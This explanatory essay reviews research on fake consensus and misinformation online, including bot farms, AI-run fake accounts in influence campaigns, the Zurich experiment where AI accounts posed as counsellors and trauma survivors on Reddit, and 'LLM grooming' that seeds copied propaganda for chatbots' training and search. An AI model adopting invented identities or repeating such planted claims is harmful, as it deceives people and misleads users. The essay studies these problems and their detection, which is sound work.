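Suppose the river town is arguing about a flood barrier. A feed shows one post for the barrier and one against it to 1,000 people each, and 2% of readers like each post, so both have 20 likes. Someone then adds 200 fake likes to the post against the barrier. The feed's algorithm promotes posts with many likes, so it shows this one to another 10,000 people, and 2% of them like it too. The post against the barrier now has 420 likes, while the post for it still has 20.

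In this example, the 220 real people who liked the post did so for their own reasons, and the fake likes persuaded no one. But a reader who compares the totals will think the barrier's opponents outnumber its supporters by 21 to 1. If the platform then deletes the fake likes, the ratio falls only to 11 to 1, because the extra readers have already seen the post.

The gap grows if readers also like a post because others seem to have liked it. They may take its popularity as a sign that it is right, or they may want to be on the winning side. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, call this the bandwagon effect and warn that it can become self-perpetuating.

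### Experiments on following others

Even a single fake upvote can influence how other people vote. In a 2013 study, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor randomly gave one fake upvote to some of about 101,000 comments on a social news site. The next reader was 32% more likely to upvote these comments than untouched ones, which would raise a 5% chance to 6.6%. The upvoted comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them.

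Popularity can depend largely on luck. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let 14,341 people download unfamiliar songs. Some participants chose without knowing what others had chosen, while the rest joined one of eight groups and saw how often their own group had downloaded each song. One song came 26th out of 48 among those who chose alone, but first in one group and 40th in another. Salganik and Watts later showed new participants a popularity ranking in reverse order. Most songs' actual popularity shifted toward their false ranking, although the best songs eventually recovered.

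Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s tested whether people would follow others on a question of fact rather than taste, by asking which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People working alone were wrong less than 1% of the time. When everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, participants agreed with it 37% of the time. When one other person answered correctly, participants made about a quarter as many errors as they did when the rest of the group was unanimous. Asch's participants had to disagree with strangers face to face, so readers of a comment thread probably feel less pressure. But his results suggest that a few visible dissenters could protect readers from a large fake majority.

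Other kinds of attention seem to have very little effect. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users a public award worth $1, with a private message from either an apparent person or an obvious bot. The awards did not make users more active, in a sample of 2,442 posts and comments that included a comparison group that got nothing. Users who learned that a bot had picked them by lottery wrote slightly less afterwards, but this could be chance, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them. An award praises one person and doesn't show what a crowd believes, so the study is only indirect evidence about false agreement.

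It is also uncertain whether many accounts influence people more than one account that posts just as often. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) tested this in a simulated social network of AI agents and found no reliable advantage for many sources over one when exposure was equal, but people may respond differently.

The same influence can lead people towards the truth. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people rated how strongly they believed a claim, saw a few other ratings with reasons, then rated the claim again. Some of these other ratings came from a bot that always gave the correct rating and adapted its reasons to the reader.

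### Two campaigns before generative AI

In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used people to do work that AI can now do. According to Williams and colleagues, about 400 staff produced almost 1,000 items a week at the campaign's height, posted them through 470 pages, groups and accounts, and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. The 126 million includes anyone who may have had at least one of the posts in their feed, whether or not they read it.

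Schroeder and colleagues cite a study by Gregory Eady and others in which 1% of Twitter users accounted for 70% of exposure to the agency's posts, and exposure had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The most exposed users were strong Republicans, who had little room to move further in the direction the agency favoured. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency also wanted to spread uncertainty and distrust, so it may have partly succeeded without changing any votes.

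The largest known case of fake agreement targeted a US regulator. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, and received more than 22 million. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted about 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, many in the names of real people who had not agreed to it. A 19-year-old student had used software to submit 7.7 million comments opposing repeal under invented names.

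The two sides had roughly equal numbers of fakes, but the total was still uninformative because about four in five comments were fake. Ryan Singel, then at Stanford, recovered some of the lost evidence by looking only at the roughly 800,000 comments that were not copies or close variants of others. He found that 99.7% of them opposed repeal. People who write their own comments are not typical of the public, so this doesn't show that 99.7% of Americans opposed repeal. Singel's method would also work less well now that language models can vary the wording of fake comments.

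The commission repealed the rule that December. Its chairman had proposed the repeal before the comment period began, so the fake comments may not have affected the outcome.

### AI takes over the writing

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, a 2023 paper by Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of the Observatory on Social Media, describes more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT. The accounts promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news sites, and they replied to and shared one another's posts. Software for detecting AI text could not tell them from human accounts, but their patterns of coordination distinguished them. Yang and Menczer first noticed the accounts because some had posted ChatGPT's refusals by mistake, so a more careful operator might have escaped notice.

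Governments were also experimenting with coordinated accounts. In July 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice announced action against 968 accounts in what it called an AI-enhanced Russian bot farm (*Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*, 2024).

In the best-documented covert use of AI in a debate, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI accounts argue with users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked the best, and one of the accounts posted it. Some replies used the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, as guessed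 from their earlier posts.

The accounts often used false identities. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments adopted an identity, such as that of a professional or a trauma survivor, and 65% appealed to personal experience. When somebody writes "as a trauma counsellor, I've seen this many times", readers treat it as testimony from someone with relevant knowledge. Here the counsellor and the experience were both invented, so the claim had no value as evidence.

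The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users in April. Users objected that they had never agreed to take part and that the researchers had profiled them. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments, but argued that the question was important enough to justify breaking it. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

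In a draft they later withdrew, the researchers reported that their comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. Users of r/changemyview have volunteered to be persuaded, so the rate elsewhere would probably be lower. The experiment also provides little evidence about false agreement. Its 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so users nearly always met only one invented person at a time.

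### Campaigns of 2025 and 2026

By 2026 AI had become routine in covert campaigns. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) found generative AI in every network it described. A year earlier, mainly the best-resourced groups had used it to produce content. Some networks in the 2026 report used it only for profile pictures, while others invented people with biographies, faces and videos of them speaking.

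Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model, Claude. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* summarises a *New York Times* investigation into campaigns from China, Iran and Israel, in which AI agents opened and ran thousands of fake accounts. The table gives some of the largest and smallest cases from these three sources.

| Who ran it | Accounts and sites | What is known of the audience | Source |
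|---|---|---|---|
| A network in Israel, probably for several clients | 215 Facebook accounts, 1,044 Instagram accounts and 4 Pages | About 248,000 accounts followed it on Instagram and 32,500 followed its Pages | Meta |
| A network in France and Spain, probably for Russian clients | 8 Facebook accounts, 6 Instagram accounts and 24 Pages | About 184,200 accounts followed its Pages | Meta |
| A Russian network promoting an invented think tank | 7 Facebook accounts, 8 Instagram accounts and 9 Pages | About 200 accounts followed it on Instagram and 200 followed its Pages | Meta |
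| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | About 70 fake news sites and over 320 X accounts | Little visible engagement | Anthropic |
| A Turkish company selling election services in Malaysia | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | No evidence that it spread into real communities | Anthropic |
| IntelEye, an Israeli company | About 1,000 working accounts | Not very successful, according to its co-founder | The Jerusalem Post |

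IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and describes the accounts as defensive research. Its bots posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu before an Israeli election.

Several of these operators were clearly trying to create false agreement. The Israeli network in the first row ran pages that posed as local news outlets, religious groups and activists, and its automated accounts used AI to write relevant comments under the pages' posts. The operators called this "Mother-Child" and used it to get the posts seen by more people, much as fake likes were used on the barrier post. In Malaysia, a user of the Turkish company's software asked it to give the prime minister's account a million artificial views.

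Another method was to fake opinion polls, which readers might well trust even if they have learned to distrust likes. Meta removed a Russian network that ran surveys with leading questions, some in the name of a fictitious research institute, and then advertised the results as statistics.

Operators can also exaggerate support for opinions that people really hold. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that X identified 200,000 Chinese bot accounts in August 2026, about 200 of which posted against AI data centres and amplified posts by real American citizens. Those citizens opposed the data centres, so only the apparent size of the opposition was misleading. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as US residents and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States.

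Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* found that Russian and Chinese fake accounts on X halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, while the number of accounts from each country stayed between 5,000 and 11,000. The company, which tracks such accounts, thinks the operators are using AI to improve their posts rather than to post more. X's figure of 200,000 accounts is far higher, perhaps because X has private data or counted bots with no political purpose.

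### What AI swarms would add

Schroeder and 21 colleagues warned about AI swarms in *Science* in 2026. They argue that the Internet Research Agency was limited because it depended on people, who are expensive, work slowly and can test only a few ideas at a time. A swarm could run thousands of personas day and night, adapt its messages to each community, and quickly copy whatever worked best. It could also place the same view in groups that otherwise disagree, so that the view seemed to have support on all sides.

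The group says the harms it describes depend partly on whether platforms keep rewarding engagement, and that people may respond by relying more on verified news outlets or smaller communities. The table separates what investigators have since documented from what is still a forecast.

| Part of the argument | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| One operator can run about a thousand fake accounts with software | Documented in Malaysia and Israel |
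| AI can give personas consistent faces, biographies and videos | Documented by Meta |
| AI agents can open accounts and coordinate their messages | US officials described this to *The New York Times* |
| Agents can revise a campaign's aims and divide up the work among themselves | Forecast |
| Swarms can settle in communities and gradually change their norms | Forecast |
| False agreement from swarms changes opinions on a large scale | Forecast |

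*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. It distinguishes four levels of automation. At the first, people use AI to write or translate posts. At the second, people direct a set of AI personas. At the third, agents adapt their messages or targets to reactions, with less supervision. At the fourth, agents also revise their own intermediate goals. Most documented campaigns seem to be at the first two levels. Those in the *New York Times* investigation may have reached the third, depending on how much their agents learned from the responses.

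Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed teams of people and AI to be the more immediate problem. The people know the local language and politics and may have real reputations, while the AI writes messages in large numbers. A local influencer who edits and posts AI-written messages for a campaign is not a bot and may agree with the messages. But if fifty influencers do this, their followers will see what look like fifty independent opinions, when all of the messages come from the same campaign.

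Writing convincing text is no longer much of a technical obstacle to running fake accounts. Williams and colleagues asked 13 language models to write false election news, fake profiles, posts and replies for a British audience. Most complied, and in tests with 2,340 people, almost all the models released since 2022 produced text that readers failed to identify as AI-written more than half the time. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports on documents suggesting that the Chinese company GoLaxy was using AI to study social media profiles and create personas for Taiwan and Hong Kong. The documents show what GoLaxy was trying to build but don't establish that it worked.

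### Text written for chatbots

Some false agreement is meant for software rather than human readers. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few visitors. The network seems to be aimed mainly at the software that collects text for language models. They call this "LLM grooming".

If developers include such text in a chatbot's training data, the model may learn its claims, which would then affect answers until the model is replaced. A chatbot that searches the web can also find the text while answering a question. Influence through search is quicker and works best on obscure subjects. If someone asks whether a particular village flooded last night and the only five pages about it are copies of one false report, the chatbot may cite all five as sources.

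Some evidence supports the training route. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research by Waight and others, who found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data and showed that further training on it could make models more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. But that material came largely from an ordinary state media system and was not necessarily written to influence chatbots.

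Evidence about the Pravda network's effect is mixed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that when ten leading chatbots were asked about the network's false claims, they repeated them in about a third of their answers. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in only 5% of answers and cited Pravda sites in 8%, mostly on subjects with few reliable sources. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Both tests are too old to show how the chatbots of late 2026 would perform.

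### How researchers detect coordination

Researchers look for accounts whose behavior is too similar to be a coincidence. Suppose 1,000 links are circulating and each account shares ten of them at random. Two unconnected accounts would have 0.1 links in common on average, so a pair with nine in common would look very suspicious.

Real people don't choose links at random. Two members of the same angling club may share nine of the same links because they read the same newsletter. Coincidences are also common in large groups. Any 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so a match with a one-in-a-million chance per pair would still occur about 50 times. Researchers therefore look for clusters of similar accounts and for several kinds of similarity at once, such as what the accounts post, when they post and whom they follow.

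Coordination can be detected even when each message looks human. Anthropic noticed signs of it in the French agency's network when supposedly independent news sites published almost identical articles about a conflict in central Africa within three minutes. Meta found the networks in its report through behaviour, technical data and links between accounts, and concludes that these methods still work against campaigns that use AI. But its conclusion is based only on the networks it caught, and it cannot know how many it missed.

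Genuine campaigns can look much the same. Suppose a residents' group emails its members a short text supporting the flood barrier, and 300 of them post it within an hour. Some have opened accounts just to take part. A detector could correctly flag the posts as coordinated, but it would be a mistake to infer that the people are fake. Their posts are still good evidence that 300 people support the barrier, even if few of them reached that view independently. Schroeder and colleagues accept that such campaigns are difficult to tell from malicious ones.

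People who dislike a movement may be too quick to see bots behind it. After strikes on data centres belonging to the Russian company Yandex, viral posts claimed that accounts supporting the German party AfD, Reform UK and Donald Trump's MAGA movement had suddenly gone quiet. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* checked the claims and found no notable decline. Someone who believed the posts would have dismissed many real supporters as fake and underestimated the movements' popularity.

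### Whether fake agreement works

The most common objection to these warnings is that hardly anyone pays attention to the fakes, and much of the evidence supports it. Anthropic reports that most of the content it found drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest reach came through established state broadcasters. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found that engagement depended mainly on how popular the posting accounts already were, and that using AI did not seem decisive. If people mostly ignore unknown accounts, making posts easier to write will not help an operator much.

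The evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic stopped some operations before they had time to build an audience, and the operations that investigators catch may be less skilful than those they miss. A few operations did gain large followings, but a follower count may include other fake accounts and does not show that anyone changed their mind.

Fake agreement can also have an effect without persuading the public. The 2017 comments were meant for a regulator, and fake likes are partly meant for a ranking algorithm. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues warn that journalists, election monitors and officials who use social media to judge public opinion may mistake a synthetic consensus for a real one. If the town's councillors count comments before voting on the barrier, a few hundred fakes could affect their decision even if residents ignored them.

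Renée DiResta, who studies influence campaigns, accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase both their quantity and their quality. As of October 2026, she considered it still uncertain whether such campaigns influence public opinion.

To measure an effect, researchers would need records of who saw the fake posts and a comparable group who did not. Comparing everyone who saw them with everyone who didn't would be misleading, because feeds tend to show political posts to people who already agree. Researchers would also need to ask both groups, before and after the campaign, what they think of the barrier and what share of the town they believe supports it. A campaign might change people's estimates of support long before it changed their own opinions.

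Detecting small effects requires very large samples. A simple comparison needs about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 50% to 51%. Surveying the same people before and after reduces that number, but Eady and colleagues had only about 1,500 respondents, few of them heavily exposed. Their results are good evidence against a large effect on the people they surveyed, but cannot rule out a shift of one percentage point, enough to decide a close election.

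The r/changemyview dispute shows why researchers can't just release fake accounts to study their effects. They could instead recruit volunteers for an artificial social network, tell them that some accounts may be fake, and vary how many accounts appear to agree. But the warning could make the volunteers more suspicious than usual. A platform could also hide suspected fake accounts from a random group of users while it investigates, then compare that group's opinions with everyone else's. This would measure the effect of real campaigns without adding new deception, but it would miss campaigns the platform didn't already suspect.

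## How does misinformation spread in online communities, and what has AI changed?

False claims also spread without an organized campaign. A resident who mistakes a photograph of an old flood for one taken tonight may share it to warn friends, and some of them will share it again. Researchers studied this kind of spread for years before generative AI, and their results suggest which parts AI could change.

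### Sharing, seeing and believing

Researchers usually measure spread in cascades. A cascade is one original post and all the reposts that trace back to it. Its size is the number of people who posted or reposted, its depth is the length of the longest chain of reposts, and its breadth is the largest number of people who are the same number of reposts away from the original. If ten people separately post the same rumour and nobody reposts it, the rumour has ten cascades of size one.

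Two cascades of the same size can have very different shapes. If a shop posts the old photograph and 99 followers repost it directly, the cascade has a depth of 1 and a breadth of 99. If each person instead reposts it from the one before, the depth is 99 and the breadth is 1. Researchers also use "structural virality", the average number of steps between pairs of people in the cascade, which is about 2 in the first case and 34 in the second.

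These measures count people who shared a post, but far more people usually see it. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) analysed 98 Facebook cascades that contained 117 million posts. More than 200 million people viewed these posts over 4 billion times, or about 34 views per post. Researchers outside the platforms usually can't see view data, so they often count "potential exposures", meaning posts from accounts that a person follows, whether or not the person saw them.

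People who see a post also may not believe it. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues compared Facebook users whose feeds included reshared posts during the 2020 US election with randomly chosen users whose feeds did not. Reshares increased how much political news people saw but had no detectable effect on their beliefs or opinions. Even sharing a post doesn't prove belief, since a resident may repost the photograph to ask whether it is real.

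### True and false news on Twitter

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) examined about 126,000 cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, involving around 3 million people. They looked for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, found the tweet each reply answered, and collected that tweet's retweets. The sites agreed with one another at least 95% of the time about which stories were true.

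False stories spread further and faster than true ones in every subject, especially politics. True stories rarely involved more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely involved between 1,000 and 100,000. A false story was about 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after accounting for the original author's activity and follower count. Novelty may be part of the reason. False stories differed more than true ones from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

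The true stories in this comparison were unusual because fact-checkers had chosen to check them, which they seldom do with accurate posts about everyday matters such as bus times. To test whether this mattered, the researchers had three students check 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking site had covered, and the results were nearly identical. But a rumour-detection program had helped to find those stories, so they were probably also more contentious than most posts.

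A retweet is weak evidence that a disputed claim is false. If half of disputed claims are false, and false ones are 1.7 times as likely to be retweeted as true ones, a retweeted claim has a 63% chance of being false. This estimate would not apply to ordinary posts.

A modest difference in reposting at each step can add up to a large difference in the size of a cascade. For example, if each post of a true story leads to an average of 0.5 reposts and each post of a false story leads to 0.85 (70% more), the average cascade will involve two people for a true story and nearly seven for a false one.

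*Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) found that size explains almost all the differences in shape that Vosoughi and colleagues had reported between true and false news cascades. Larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader regardless of topic, and true and false cascades of the same size looked much alike. Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* concludes that a platform that warned users about stories with long chains of reposts would slow true and false news equally.

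Depth is also hard to measure because Twitter's data link every retweet to the original tweet, even when the user saw it through somebody else's retweet. Researchers therefore have to guess the chain. In *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) rebuilt over 40,000 of the cascades using different assumptions about whom people retweet. For cascades of more than about 100 people, two versions of the same cascade typically had less than a fifth of their links in common. A cascade's size doesn't depend on these guesses, so the finding that false stories involved more people is more reliable than the finding that they travelled through longer chains.

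González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) found in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* that misinformation spread more slowly than other political content on the platform around the 2020 US election. Their data covered over a billion posts by more than 110 million users, according to Reissman's *A New Study Uncovers How Information Spread on Facebook*. Misinformation depended on a small group of users passing it from person to person, whereas other content often went directly from popular Pages to their followers. Facebook's aggressive moderation before the election also slowed it down.

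### The few people who share most of it

Most people rarely share fake news. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to US voter records and followed them for four months. It counted as fake news any link to a site that looks like a news outlet but lacks proper editorial checks, even if the story was true. It did not count false stories in mainstream newspapers.

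About 16 people, or 0.1% of the accounts, posted 80% of the links to these sites, and 1% of accounts received 80% of the potential exposures. Among everyone else, the average person had 204 such links available in their feed in the last month of the campaign. If people see about 5% of what is available, as the researchers assume, that person saw about ten. These links made up 1.2% of the political links in an average feed.

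Grinberg and colleagues also found that people were no more likely to share a link from a fake news site than one from another site, as long as both suited their politics. Vosoughi and colleagues' finding can still hold, because they compared individual stories rather than publishers. An unreliable site could publish many dull articles that nobody shares and a few false ones that spread widely.

A larger study of the 2020 election found that sharing was similarly concentrated. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) followed 664,391 registered voters and found that 2,107 of them shared 80% of the fake news. These supersharers were 58 years old on average, and 59% were women. They seem to have shared most of it manually, since about three-quarters of their tweets were retweets and their posting times showed no sign of automation.

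About 5% of the voters followed at least one supersharer, and political news in these followers' feeds was 2.5 times as likely to come from fake news sites as in the average feed. For 11% of these followers, supersharers were the only source of fake news.

Share counts are therefore a poor guide to how many people believe a story. A resident who sees fifty links to false stories about the flood barrier might conclude that many people in town believe them, even though two or three neighbours posted nearly all of the links.

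It is harder to tell who influences others than who shares a story. Twitter's data credit every retweet to the original author, so they leave out people who helped a story spread by retweeting it. When DeVerna and colleagues tried to correct for this, their lists of the most influential accounts on Twitter and Bluesky overlapped with the uncorrected lists by only about 10% to 33%. This problem doesn't affect counts of who shared fake news, but it could affect claims about whose sharing mattered most.

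### How much bots contribute

Some researchers have found that bots, which can post far more than people do, account for much of the spread of misinformation. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018) collected nearly 14 million tweets that linked to articles from 120 unreliable sites in 2016 and 2017. They used Botometer to identify likely bots. These accounts were especially active in the first few seconds after an article appeared, and they tended to mention users with many followers. One mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that linked to the same false claim about illegal votes. People retweeted likely bots almost as much as they retweeted one another.

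Other studies suggest that bots matter less, or matter only in some settings. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* identified automated accounts by the software they used to tweet, while *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* used a version of Botometer that scores accounts from 0 to 1. The table compares their results with those of the studies above.

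| Study | What the researchers examined | What they found about bots |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Accounts linking to unreliable sites | About 6% were likely bots, and these sent 31% of the tweets |
| *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* | Automated accounts linking to different kinds of news | Those spreading fake news were much more active than those spreading other news |
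| Vosoughi and colleagues | True and false stories, with and without bots | Bots sped up both about equally |
| *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* | Tweets about vaccines | The median daily bot score was 0.25 for links to unreliable sites and 0.22 for all vaccine tweets |
| Baribi-Bartov and colleagues | Voters who shared the most fake news | At most 7.1% were bots |

Some of these studies address different questions. Suppose people retweet a false story 170 times and a true one 100 times, and bots add 30% to each, for totals of 221 and 130. Bots have sent nearly a quarter of the retweets, but the false story still has 70% more than the true one, just as it would without them. Shao and colleagues could therefore be right that bots send a lot of misinformation, and Vosoughi and colleagues right that people are the reason it outpaces the truth. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues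 started from voter records, which would exclude most bots.

There is still some disagreement about the role of bots. Shao and colleagues found that human activity around unreliable articles rose disproportionately with bot activity, but saw no such pattern for fact-checks. They also argue that Vosoughi and colleagues overlooked bots that reshare links first posted by people. However, bot operators and other users may have picked the same articles because both expected them to be popular, so an experiment would be needed to show that the bots caused the human activity. Bot detectors also sometimes mistake very active people for bots, although Shao and colleagues found that Botometer did not simply give active accounts higher scores.

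### Why false claims last in some communities

In Grinberg and colleagues' study, 56% of people with at least two fake news links in their feeds had links from five or more fake news sites. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues cite research showing that repeated exposure makes people more likely to believe a false claim. Readers are wrong to treat repetition as added evidence if the sites copied the story from one another, but they may have no way of knowing that.

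Loyalty to a group also affects what people share. Grinberg and colleagues found that people were usually much more willing to share a story from a source on their own side, whether or not that source was a fake news site. If an opponent of the flood barrier is equally willing to share true and false stories against it, the fact that they shared a story is evidence of which side they are on, but not of whether the story is true.

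Strong emotions can help a rumour last longer. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* found that false rumours on Twitter contained a higher proportion of words expressing disgust, fear and surprise than true ones. Cascades of false rumours lasted 150 hours on average, compared with 72 hours for true ones. Killian McLoughlin, William Brady and colleagues reported in 2024 that links to unreliable sites provoked more outrage than links to trustworthy ones, and that people were more willing to share outrageous stories without reading them first.

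People also learn from their community how much outrage to express. In a 2021 study of 7,331 Twitter users, Brady and colleagues found that those who received more likes and shares for outraged tweets tended to express more outrage later. In more politically extreme networks, outrage was more common and depended less on this feedback. An angry post about the barrier is therefore weaker evidence of serious wrongdoing when it comes from a group where outrage is common. Members who doubt a rumour may also keep quiet to avoid a hostile reply, so a lack of objections is weak evidence that the others believe it.

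### True stories that mislead

Studies of false stories and unreliable sites leave out accurate stories that give a false impression. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand compared how false stories and these misleading ones affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. They estimated how persuasive each story on Facebook was and how many people had seen it. Unflagged content that encouraged doubts about vaccines had 46 times the impact of misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*.

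MIT Sloan (2024) explains that the difference came from exposure, because the unflagged content was less persuasive but much more widely seen. For example, more than 50 million Facebook users viewed the *Chicago Tribune* story "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", which received over six times as many views as all the flagged content combined, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*.

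A story can be true and still be very weak evidence for what readers infer from it. Suppose 10 million people, each with a one in 1,000 chance of dying in a given year, receive a harmless vaccine. About 380 of them will die within two weeks of receiving it. A newspaper could easily find such a death whether or not the vaccine was dangerous, so a headline about one should barely change a reader's estimate of the risk.

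Facebook limits the spread of posts that fact-checkers rate false, which may be one reason so few people saw the flagged falsehoods. The 46-fold difference therefore does not show that those posts would have been harmless if Facebook had left them alone. The estimate also concerns people's intentions, and some who became less keen on the vaccine may still have had it.

### More misinformation, but is it better?

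AI has made misinformation cheaper to produce. Williams and colleagues cite Hanley and Durumeric, who found that the number of AI-written articles rose by 474% on disinformation sites between January 2022 and May 2023, compared with 57% on mainstream news sites. These figures describe growth from a low starting point and don't show how many people read the articles.

Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. After the site started using AI, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. AI therefore seems to have let the operators produce more articles without making them less persuasive, although a study of one site can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same time. The study also doesn't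 show whether the site's audience grew.

Experiments have found little difference between AI-written and human-written misinformation. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) surveyed 27,227 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each participant saw eight short news items about the war in Ukraine, half of them fake. GPT-4o had written a second version of each original item from its headline and made a picture to go with it. Participants learned only afterwards which items came from AI.

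| | Rated mostly or completely real | Willing to share |
|---|---|---|
| Real items | 57% | 34% |
| Fake items | 34% | 26% |
| Human-written items | 44% | 29% |
| AI-written items | 47% | 31% |

Whether an item was true made much more difference than who wrote it, and the pattern was similar across the 27 countries. But GPT-4o started from headlines that people had chosen or invented, so the experiment tested its writing and pictures rather than its ability to make up a convincing false story. More capable models might do better.

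People in this survey were less willing to share fake items than real ones, but Vosoughi and colleagues found that Twitter users retweeted false stories more than true ones. Both results can be true because a survey gives every participant equal weight, while a small number of very active people can determine what spreads on a platform. People may also share different things than they say they would.

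Earlier experiments gave mixed results. Williams and colleagues describe one by Spitale and others in which participants were slightly worse at recognising that a tweet was false when GPT-3 had written it than when a person had. In another, by Bashardoust and others, participants judged AI-generated fake news less accurate than human-written fake news. Telling readers that AI wrote something may not protect them. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) found that a one-sided AI-written article about economics influenced readers' reasoning whether the byline named a person or ChatGPT.

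There is only weak evidence that precise targeting makes AI-written misinformation more effective. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which political messages that GPT-4 tailored to readers' personal characteristics were not significantly more persuasive than generic ones. AI may be more useful for writing about places that operators previously ignored. The false election content that Williams and colleagues obtained from language models included claims about voting arrangements in particular areas. A foreign operator would once have needed someone who knew the area to write a believable rumour about its polling stations.

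### AI-generated misinformation on X

Survey experiments make people look at each item, so they can't show what would spread on a real platform. Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs (2025) studied 91,452 misleading posts on X. They used Community Notes, which are corrections that users add to posts, to identify which posts contained AI-generated misinformation.

The AI-generated misleading posts were more often entertaining and more positive in tone than other misleading posts. They tended to come from smaller accounts but were more likely to go viral. They were rated slightly less believable and less harmful. A realistic video of a shark swimming down a flooded high street might get many more views than a false report about a flood barrier, without changing what anyone believes about the flood.

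The sample contains only posts that people noticed and corrected. An obvious or popular fake is more likely to get a note than a dull one that deceives the few people who see it, so AI-generated misinformation as a whole may be less viral and more believable than these results suggest. An AI-generated post would also count as conventional misinformation if the note's writer did not realise that AI had made it.

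The 2026 reports by Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI on covert campaigns are more recent, but they mainly cover supply and don't show whether AI has increased the harm.

### Whether supply was ever the limit

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) summarise this view as a claim that AI is unlikely to increase the quantity, quality or personalisation of disinformation, but note that Wack and colleagues have since found an increase in scale. Simon and colleagues' argument can still hold if production increases, because anyone who wanted false stories could already find plenty, and people have limited time to read. Extra stories would then mostly compete with one another for the same small audience.

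Much of the evidence on exposure supports this. In Grinberg and colleagues' study, fake news made up about 1% of the political links in an average feed. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* found only 4,888 shares of known fake news links in 60 million French political tweets (about one in 12,000), although its list of fake stories may have missed many. The vaccine results also suggest that a misleading story does the most harm when a large audience sees it, and AI cannot create that audience just by writing more stories.

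The main weakness of this argument is that it relies on averages. If AI tripled the number of fake news links in every feed and nothing else changed, someone whose political links were 1.2% fake news would now see about 3.5%, and might hardly notice. For someone who started at 20%, the share would rise to 43%. Limited attention might well reduce the increase for both, but the most exposed people have also shown the most demand for fake news. Supersharers could also pass the new material on to followers who would never have looked for it.

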